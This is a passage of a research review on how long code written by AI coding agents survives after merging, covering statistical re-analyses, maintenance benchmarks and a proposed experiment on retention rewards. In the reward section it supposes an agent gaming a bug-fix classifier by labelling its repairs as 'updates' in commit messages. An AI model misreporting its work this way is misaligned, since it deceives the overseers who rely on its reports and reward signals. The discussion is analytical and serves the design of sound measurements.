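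In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) found no clear difference in survival between agent and human code. The hazard ratio for agent code was 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. They tracked lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, so their data is more recent than AIDev's.

That ratio suggests that agent code survives for a slightly shorter time than human code, even though 75.8 percent of agent lines were unmodified at the end of the study, compared with 65.6 percent of human lines. These raw figures are misleading because agent lines were younger on average, so developers had had less time to modify them, and because agent and human lines were spread differently across fast-changing and slow-changing projects. The Cox model accounts for both differences.

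The average also hides large differences between projects. Agent lines lasted much longer than human lines in some repositories and much less time in others. Xia and Miller tested project characteristics that might explain this, and only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant effect. The hazard ratio for agent code was about 6 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points in that share.

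This fits the idea that reviewers remove faults that would otherwise need fixing after the merge. The evidence is modest, because the six characteristics together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller also say that agent code needed more maintenance in projects with weak testing, but their own estimate is in the opposite direction. Agent code needed more maintenance in projects where tests made up more of the changed files, although this result could easily be chance.

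### More bug fixes despite similar survival

Survival doesn't distinguish bug fixes from feature additions, so Xia and Miller also classified the commits that modified each line. Developers and agents made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agent lines at a 49 percent higher rate than to human lines (hazard ratio 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12).

Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. Overall survival was similar because other changes, such as those to formatting, releases and build settings, were less common in agent code. A survival rate counts all changes equally, so it does not show that bug fixes changed 13 more of every 1,000 lines in agent code.

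In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found more fixes after agent pull requests, based on whether another pull request fixed the same file within 30 days. According to Rahman and colleagues, this happened after 3.68 percent of agent pull requests and 2.34 percent of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of a fix (the number of pull requests that needed one divided by the number that didn't) were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests. The relative difference is large, but it amounts to about 13 more fixes per 1,000 pull requests.

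Sawada and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026). As Rahman and colleagues summarise it, developers most often changed agent-created files to extend features and human-created files to fix bugs. This doesn't directly contradict the other finding, because Sawada and colleagues compared the reasons for changes, not how often each kind happened. For example, if one group of files gets 10 bug fixes and 30 new features, and another gets 8 bug fixes and 4 new features, bug fixes are the most common reason for changes only in the second group, even though it had fewer of them.

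Findings also seem to differ on who maintains agent code. Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83 percent of the maintenance on agent-created files, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the original agent made 69.6 percent of the follow-up fixes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, people made 87.7 percent of the commits that modified agent code. Nearly all the agent commits came from the agent that had written the code. Devin, for example, made 85 of the 88 agent commits that modified its code.

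Agents sometimes change their own code to continue a piece of work rather than to correct it. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases where Devin had modified its own lines, typically within days of the merge. In 14 of them, Devin was continuing the original work, either finishing the same task or moving to the next in a series. A reward based on survival would penalise an agent for working in small steps, because each step modifies lines from the one before.

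Security findings also conflict. Xia and Miller ran Semgrep on each commit and found 14 percent more security warnings per line in agent code than in human code. Kraishan found that agent code was less likely to contain a risky pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.63, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and keys into the code. The two studies looked for different patterns, and agent code can have more warnings per line even if fewer agent pull requests contain any.

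### Nine choices and 88 analyses

To find out how much the method matters, Rahman and colleagues returned to the lines from *Will It Survive?* and varied nine choices:

- how to track a line
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a modification
- how to classify the reason for it
- whether to compare code across all repositories or within each one
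- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who modified it

The survival analysis used 88 specifications, each a complete combination of choices. Of these, 44 concern Devin and 44 concern the supervised assistants. In each group, 22 compare code across all repositories and 22 compare it within each repository.

Some researchers check whether the text at a line's original line number is still the same. This can overcount modifications, because edits elsewhere in a file can move a line. By this method, developers had modified 64.5 percent of a sample of human lines. The figure was 29.0 percent when Rahman and colleagues followed each line through moves and renamed files. They checked a sample of lines by hand and found that only 36 percent of the modifications recorded by line number were real, compared with 99 percent of those recorded by following the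 lines.

These false modifications were more common in human code than in Devin's, so tracking by line number made Devin look better. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.99 by line number and 1.29 with the better method.

The unit also changed Devin's result. The table compares Devin's code with human code across all repositories, using the better tracking method.

| What the analysis counts | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
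|---|---|---|
| Each line once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of consecutive lines once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
| Each line once, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |

Devin's code looks more durable than human code only because of its largest pull request, which added 36,537 lines to a PDF tool called pdfme. This pull request accounts for 41.7 percent of all Devin's lines in the data, and developers modified only 4.8 percent of the lines it added. Excluding it raises the modified share of Devin's code from 21.5 percent to about 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for human code.

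The supervised assistants' results were much more stable. Of their 44 hazard ratios, 42 were below 1. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 relative to human lines in the same repositories. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1.

### Why Devin's result depends on the standard error

A hazard ratio above 1 may be due to chance, so researchers also calculate a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples. The simplest calculation treats every line as independent evidence, even though a developer who deletes a 500-line file modifies all 500 lines with a single decision.

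Clustering the standard error by repository accounts for this. It treats different repositories as independent but allows lines in the same repository to be correlated. This changes the estimated uncertainty but not the hazard ratio.

When each of Devin's lines counts once, the hazard ratio is 0.896. The standard error of its logarithm is 0.008 if lines are independent and 0.38 with clustering. The 95 percent interval is

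hazard ratio × e^(±1.96 × standard error),

which gives 0.88 to 0.91 in the first case and 0.43 to 1.89 in the second. One interval suggests near certainty that Devin's code lasts longer. The other allows for developers modifying it less than half as often as human code or almost twice as often.

The comparison involves 466,390 lines, but they provide only about as much evidence as 200 independent lines would. Clustering raises the standard error by a factor of nearly 50, and the amount of evidence is proportional to one over the square of the standard error, so the evidence shrinks by a factor of more than 2,000.

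The table shows what this does to the 22 specifications that compare Devin's code with human code across repositories.

| Lines treated as | Devin's code lasts longer | No significant difference | Devin's code modified sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Related within a pull request | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Related within a repository | 1 | 18 | 3 |

Even the last three results may be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues shuffled the authorship labels on the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses each time. In 35 percent of the shuffles, at least three specifications found that code labeled as Devin's was modified sooner. For supervised assistants, 13 of the 22 specifications still found longer survival after clustering, and fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced that many.

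When Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code only with human code in the same repository, none of the 22 specifications found a significant difference. This doesn't show that the two last equally long, because only 31 repositories contained both, too few to reliably detect a hazard ratio between 0.32 and 3.13. Even if developers were modifying Devin's code twice as fast as human code, the difference would probably not be significant in a sample this small.

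### Five published designs on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the methods of the other five groups to their own data, as closely as they could. They confirmed several of the original results, but most of those changed when they altered one choice in the method.

With Popescu and colleagues' approach, 91.7 percent of human lines survived three weeks, compared with 88.6 percent of Devin's and 81.8 percent of Claude Code's. Codex's and Copilot's lines survived more often than human lines, at 93.2 and 96.1 percent. When Rahman and colleagues compared code only within repositories, only Copilot differed significantly, and its code lasted longer. The differences Kraishan found between agents also disappeared once the analysis accounted for the repository.

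The test of Xia and Miller's finding on bug fixes matters most for retention, because code can survive and still contain faults. Rahman and colleagues found a hazard ratio for corrective changes of 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords, and 1.37 when they used language models. The first ratio suggests that agent code gets fewer fixes than human code and the second suggests that it gets more, but neither was statistically significant.

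Keyword rules can misclassify commits. One commit, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style", restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The rules counted it as a bug fix because of the word "fix", but two of the three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code.

The language models' labels are more believable than the keyword rules'. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.7 against human labels, the same as two people scored against each other. The keyword rules scored 0.38. After correcting for the language models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the commits modifying existing code were corrective, whether that code came from people, Devin or supervised assistants.

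This weakens the case that agent code needs more fixes but doesn't refute it. Xia and Miller labeled commits using better rules than a simple keyword search, with a language model for unclear cases. Their labels agreed with a person's at 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, and their data was newer. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' result is harder to check because they counted only verified fixes, while Rahman and colleagues couldn't separate fixes from other modifications.

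Rahman and colleagues turn their results into a checklist for future studies.

| Choice | Recommendation | Evidence from their data |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Follow lines through moves and renames, and confirm each modification | Tracking by line number roughly doubled the modifications recorded |
| Files and weighting | Remove generated and third-party code, and report results per line and per pull request | Including such code moved both groups' hazard ratios from about 0.9 to below 0.4 |
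| Definition of modification | Report different kinds of change separately | 18.8% of changes to a line's content affected only its spacing |
| Reason for modification | Use language models, checked against human labels | Only keyword rules found that people modified Devin's code for different reasons |
| Comparison | Compare code within the same repository | Three quarters of repositories had code from Devin or supervised assistants, but not both |
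| Uncertainty | Cluster standard errors by repository | Findings that Devin's code was modified sooner fell from 15 to 3 |
| Follow-up period | State the period and which pull requests it excludes | Requiring eight months moved Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 |
| Who modifies the code | State the unit, the period and how the study identifies agents | Agents made 25% of commits modifying Devin's code in the first week, but 14% overall |
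| Changes over time | Report early and late periods separately | The supervised assistants' ratio was 1.20 in the first 30 days and 0.45 in the next 60 |
| Reporting | Publish every reasonable combination of choices | Devin's code could appear to last longer, less long or equally long |

The long follow-up period changed Devin's result mainly by excluding pull requests merged too late to have eight months of data, including the pdfme one. When Rahman and colleagues followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.72.

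### Using post-merge survival as a reward

A company that trains a model on post-merge survival has to make many of the same choices, and those choices can determine which behaviour it rewards. Suppose model A makes one edit of 1,000 lines and nine edits of 20 lines each. Developers keep the large edit but rewrite four of the small ones. Model B makes ten edits of 20 lines each, and developers rewrite two of them.

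| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines that survive | 93% | 80% |
| Share of edits that survive | 60% | 80% |

Rewarding each surviving line favours model A, while rewarding each surviving edit favours model B. Neither method is wrong in itself, but counting lines gives a 1,000-line edit 50 times the weight of a 20-line one. If the larger edit is mostly routine code in a file that nobody opens again, training would teach the model to write more code like that.

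Tracking errors would also distort the reward. If the company's software records a renamed file as deleted, the model loses points whenever a developer reorganises a project. Teams probably reorganise active projects more often, so the model could learn to prefer the kind of code common in inactive ones. Comparing each edit with human code of the same age in the same project would remove part of this bias.

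Training data has the clustering problem too. Even a batch of a million surviving lines mainly reflects how a few large customers work if most of the lines come from them. The company could mistake one customer's decision to delete an old component for strong evidence against the model's code. Counting each customer or project as one unit when estimating uncertainty would make this mistake less likely.

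The company could penalise only bug fixes, so that the model's reward doesn't fall when developers add features. It would then need to classify each modification correctly, and the re-run of Xia and Miller's design shows that the choice of classifier can change the direction of the result. Agents also write many commit messages themselves, so if the classifier relied on words such as "fix", an agent could raise its reward by describing its repairs as updates. A classifier based on the changed code would be harder to game, but it would still miss any bug that nobody had fixed yet.

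## Experiments on extending and maintaining AI-written code

Post-merge survival measures whether anyone changed a piece of code, but not how hard the change was. Sawada and colleagues found that AI-generated files in 100 popular repositories changed less often than human-written ones. Those files may have needed fewer changes, or developers may have avoided code they didn't understand. An experiment can help separate these explanations by giving people a change to make and measuring how well they do it.

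### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 36 programming problems. The first release, described in *slop code bench*, had 18. Each problem has three to eight steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a program from a description. At each later one, it receives its own earlier program and a description of new requirements, but not its earlier conversation, so it has to read the code to learn what the program does.

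The descriptions cover only the program's outward behaviour, such as its commands and the format of its output. The agent chooses the internal structure and never sees the tests. The problems can be solved in any programming language, but Orlanski and colleagues ran them only in Python.

One of the problems, a tool for searching source code, shows how a working program can make later changes harder:

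1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or regular expressions (a notation for text patterns).
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It finds code by structure. For example, `print($X)` should match any call to `print` with one argument, whatever that argument is.
4. It accepts more kinds of rule and can fix the code it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

An agent could pass the first checkpoint with a loop that opens each `.py` file and searches its text, and the second by adding some file extensions to a list. So far, no user would have a reason to delete the code. But the third checkpoint requires the program to parse each language, which a text search can't do. The quickest solution is to leave the old loop in place and add a branch for the new kind of rule, then another at the fourth checkpoint. In one solution published by Orlanski and colleagues, the function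 that finds matches has grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contains nearly all the program's decision points. The original code could have a retention rate close to 100 percent throughout.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. One early mistake can therefore make an agent fail all the later checkpoints, so the benchmark also reports two other rates. The isolated rate ignores tests from earlier checkpoints, and the core rate uses only tests of behaviour that the description states or shows.

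GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate of the 15 models, at 14.8 percent. Its isolated rate was 28.1 percent and its core rate 66.8 percent. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. Newer models have improved only slightly on GPT-5.5's strict rate. On a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has a strict rate of 16.3 percent, or 32 checkpoints compared with GPT-5.5's 29.

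### Measuring erosion and verbosity

SlopCodeBench has two measures of code quality, neither of which depends on the tests. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of decision points in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

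Erosion is the total mass of functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines with a CC of 5, and one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20. The small functions have a mass of 20 each and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200 / 400, or 50 percent. If the agent adds a feature inside the large function, and that function grows to 144 lines and a CC of 30, erosion rises to 64 percent. If the agent instead writes two more of the small functions, erosion falls to 45 percent.

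In Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, a command-line program for managing computing resources, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Its CC rose from 13 to 92, so its mass increased about 18-fold. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options. The last version reads seven options by hand, with separate branches for `--role admin` and `--role=admin`, and the same pair for each of the other six. Changing how the program responds to a missing value means editing the code in seven places.

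Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 50 duplicate lines and 30 lines that match a pattern, and 10 of those lines are in both groups, verbosity is 70 / 200, or 35 percent.

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77 percent of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5 percent. Nearly all the increase in verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96 percent, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3 percent.

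Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The growth rates are hard to compare because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a whole set of new features to a small program, while a repository's step is the gap between two commits sampled from a history that may span many years. The standard prompt also limited the agents' task to solving the specification ("That is all you need to do"), whereas maintainers of a public project usually have reasons to care about more than that.

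A high score isn't always a sign of neglect, either. Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Whether the messier programs were harder to extend

If erosion makes code harder to build on, agents whose programs are more eroded should do worse at the next checkpoint. The table lists correlations between several properties of a program and the agent's performance at the next checkpoint.

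| Property of the program | Pass rate at next checkpoint | Cost of next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| CC of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is almost unrelated to whether the next change works, and only weakly related to its cost. The number of lines predicts both much better. This resembles the finding that projects adopting Cursor got more warnings mainly because they had more code. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled over the course of a problem, but larger programs or harder requirements could explain much of that.

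The prompts provide another test. Orlanski and colleagues gave some agents a list of bad habits to avoid and told others to plan before coding. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

| Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict rate | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| List of bad habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

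Prompting the agent with the list of bad habits cut erosion by more than half, but the agent solved fewer checkpoints. The other two GPT models tested with these prompts also wrote cleaner code, and neither solved more checkpoints under strict scoring. The prompts may have distracted the agents from correctness, hiding a real benefit of cleaner code. Eight checkpoints may also be too few for poor structure to cause much trouble. Still, it is too early to treat erosion as a measure of how hard code is to maintain. The benchmark's project page describes erosion and verbosity as "surface properties".

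The benchmark has two other limits as a test of retention. Only the agent edits the code, so no user deletes its bad edits. The benchmark also never gives an agent a well-structured version of the same program, so it can't show how much of the later failure comes from the agent's earlier choices.

### The same change on two versions of the code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) addresses the second limit with a framework called CodeThread. It takes a feature that a person and an agent have each implemented, then has an agent make the same further change to both versions. In one example, both versions pass the tests for the original feature, but the further change succeeds only on the human-written version.

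Complexity and verbosity didn't fully explain the differences CodeThread found, many of which came from subtler details of how the code behaved. Suppose two search functions behave identically except when there are no results, when one returns an empty list and the other returns nothing. The first feature's tests may never check this case. A later feature that loops over the results will then work with one function and crash with the other, even if both are short and tidy. Details like this could be one reason why erosion predicts so little in SlopCodeBench.

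*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to a longer history. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, runs each later task twice, once on the code developers had written by that point and once on the code the agent had written. The paper finds that tests starting from developers' code overstate how well agents handle their own code.

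Using the same tasks for both versions makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks on developers' code and 52 of 100 on its own code. If these were two separate sets of tasks, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. If they were the same 100 tasks, and the agent completed 50 on both versions, 10 only on the developers' and 2 only on its own, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would arise by chance only about 4 percent of the time.

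Success rates can still miss the extra work that outdated instructions cause. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested three kinds of outdated line in the files where developers give agents standing instructions about a project. Agents almost always followed an outdated test command, followed an outdated procedure in about two thirds of runs, and never followed an outdated pointer to a piece of code. In 130 of the 133 runs where they took the wrong path, they still found the right place, mostly by searching the repository. They finished the task but didn't correct the file, so the next agent would have to do the same extra work.

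In all three cases, later edits to the files also left the outdated line in place. A retention measure would count these lines as successes for as long as they stayed. The experiment measured the extra work per encounter with such a line but not the number of encounters, so it can't give the total extra work. Three cases are also too few to show which kinds of instruction generally do the most harm.

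In all these experiments, an agent does the later work. That makes them easy to repeat, but an agent may struggle with different things than a person does. It can read a 240-line function in seconds, while a person may need an hour to understand it. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page also lists a benchmark of how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. The best model passes 48.9 percent of the time, but a library that suits an agent may not suit a person.

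### Developers who inherited AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people did the later work of extending and maintaining code. It had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers, and ran in two phases between October 2024 and January 2025.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Of the 76 solutions that passed the acceptance tests, 39 came from developers using AI assistants, most often Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Because they had not written the code, the time they needed is a reasonable measure of how easy it was to extend.

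| Second phase | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who finished | 40 | 35 |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| 95% interval for the median | 106 to 180 | 118 to 210 |

The difference of 37 minutes could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its 95 percent interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The two groups' times also overlapped heavily. If one developer were picked at random from each group, the one extending AI-assisted code would finish first about 54 percent of the time.

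Borg and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of the extended code either. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from the code-analysis company CodeScene, where Borg works. In a separate statistical model, code from habitual AI users took an estimated 12.6 percent less time to extend, but the plausible range was from 46 percent less to 33 percent more.

The result is evidence against large harms, but the study could easily have missed small ones. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase and got 75. That gave the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17 percent chance of detecting one of 0.2, which would still matter to a company maintaining millions of lines of code.

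The times are imprecise. Almost half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with participants' own estimates. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If bad code made some of the others give up, their difficulties are missing from the results.

The comparison also mixes the effect of AI with differences between the developers. In the first phase, the researchers gave AI assistants only to developers who already liked using them, because others might not have followed the instructions. That group had more Java beginners, and the statistical model adjusts for this, but it may have differed in other ways too.

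Some AI-assisted solutions were also very large. One developer who pushed the AI as far as possible added 10,788 lines for a task that took the typical developer fewer than 200. About 90 percent of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library. The solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase, because the score averages over files and doesn't penalise unnecessary size. Borg and colleagues list this kind of bloat as a risk for future studies.

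The second task was a single change to a small program, and some participants found it too simple. Duplicated code would hardly matter in such a task, because a developer making one change may never come across the second copy of a function. Most of the participants' tools also predate agents that write whole features on their own.

### An experiment on training for retention

All these experiments compare code by who or what wrote it. None compares edits that users kept with edits they removed, and none trains a model on retention and then measures how easy its code is to maintain. Longer observational studies are planned. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a study of how AI code adds to maintenance costs across releases, describes the long-term effects as "insufficiently understood". But observing projects wouldn't isolate the effect of rewarding a model for retention.

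A direct experiment would start with several copies of one coding model and train them on real users with different rewards:

| Group | Reward |
|---|---|
| Control | Users' replies to the agent |
| Retention | Users' replies, plus whether each edit is still there after an hour |
| Retention with a check | The same, minus a penalty for duplicating existing code |

The company would assign whole teams to a group at random, since colleagues work on the same code. It would also need several training runs per group, because two runs with the same reward can produce somewhat different models. With only one run per reward, the company couldn't tell whether a difference between groups came from the reward or from chance.

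After training, the company would freeze the models and give them all the same tasks. Each model would extend its own code through five checkpoints, as in SlopCodeBench, which gives duplication and awkward structure time to build up. Then developers who don't know which model wrote the code would make a sixth change, as in *Echoes of AI*. Some of these changes should affect behaviour that a model is likely to have duplicated. If a program formats prices in three places, for instance, the task could be to add a second currency.

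The main outcome would be the time developers need to reach a version that passes hidden tests. The researchers should also count developers who give up and report how often each model's code failed before the handover. If they studied only programs that passed, a model that failed on the hardest tasks might seem to write code that is easier to maintain.

The study would need about 390 developers in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If only a third finished, as in *Echoes of AI*, about 2,400 in total would have to start. The study would need fewer developers if each one extended one program from each model, in random order. If a developer's two completion times had a correlation of 0.5, about 200 people finishing both tasks would be enough.

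The company would also measure retention during training and compare it with how long developers take to extend the programs. If the retention group's edits last longer and developers extend its programs faster, the model has learned something useful about maintainability from the reward. If the edits last longer but the programs take more time to extend, the model has learned to write code that people leave alone for other reasons, and the third group would show whether a penalty for duplication is enough to fix this.

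Researchers could first run a smaller study that doesn't require training a model. They could take pairs of edits that different users received for similar requests, where one user kept the edit and the other removed it within an hour. They would restore the removed edits, discard pairs where either edit fails its tests, and ask developers to build on the rest. If the kept edits were no easier to extend than the removed ones, researchers would have little reason to expect a retention reward to improve maintainability.

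Only a company with many users could train the models, but outside researchers could run the maintenance tasks if the company gave them access to the frozen versions. Cursor already trains Composer in real time, so it has most of what the training requires.
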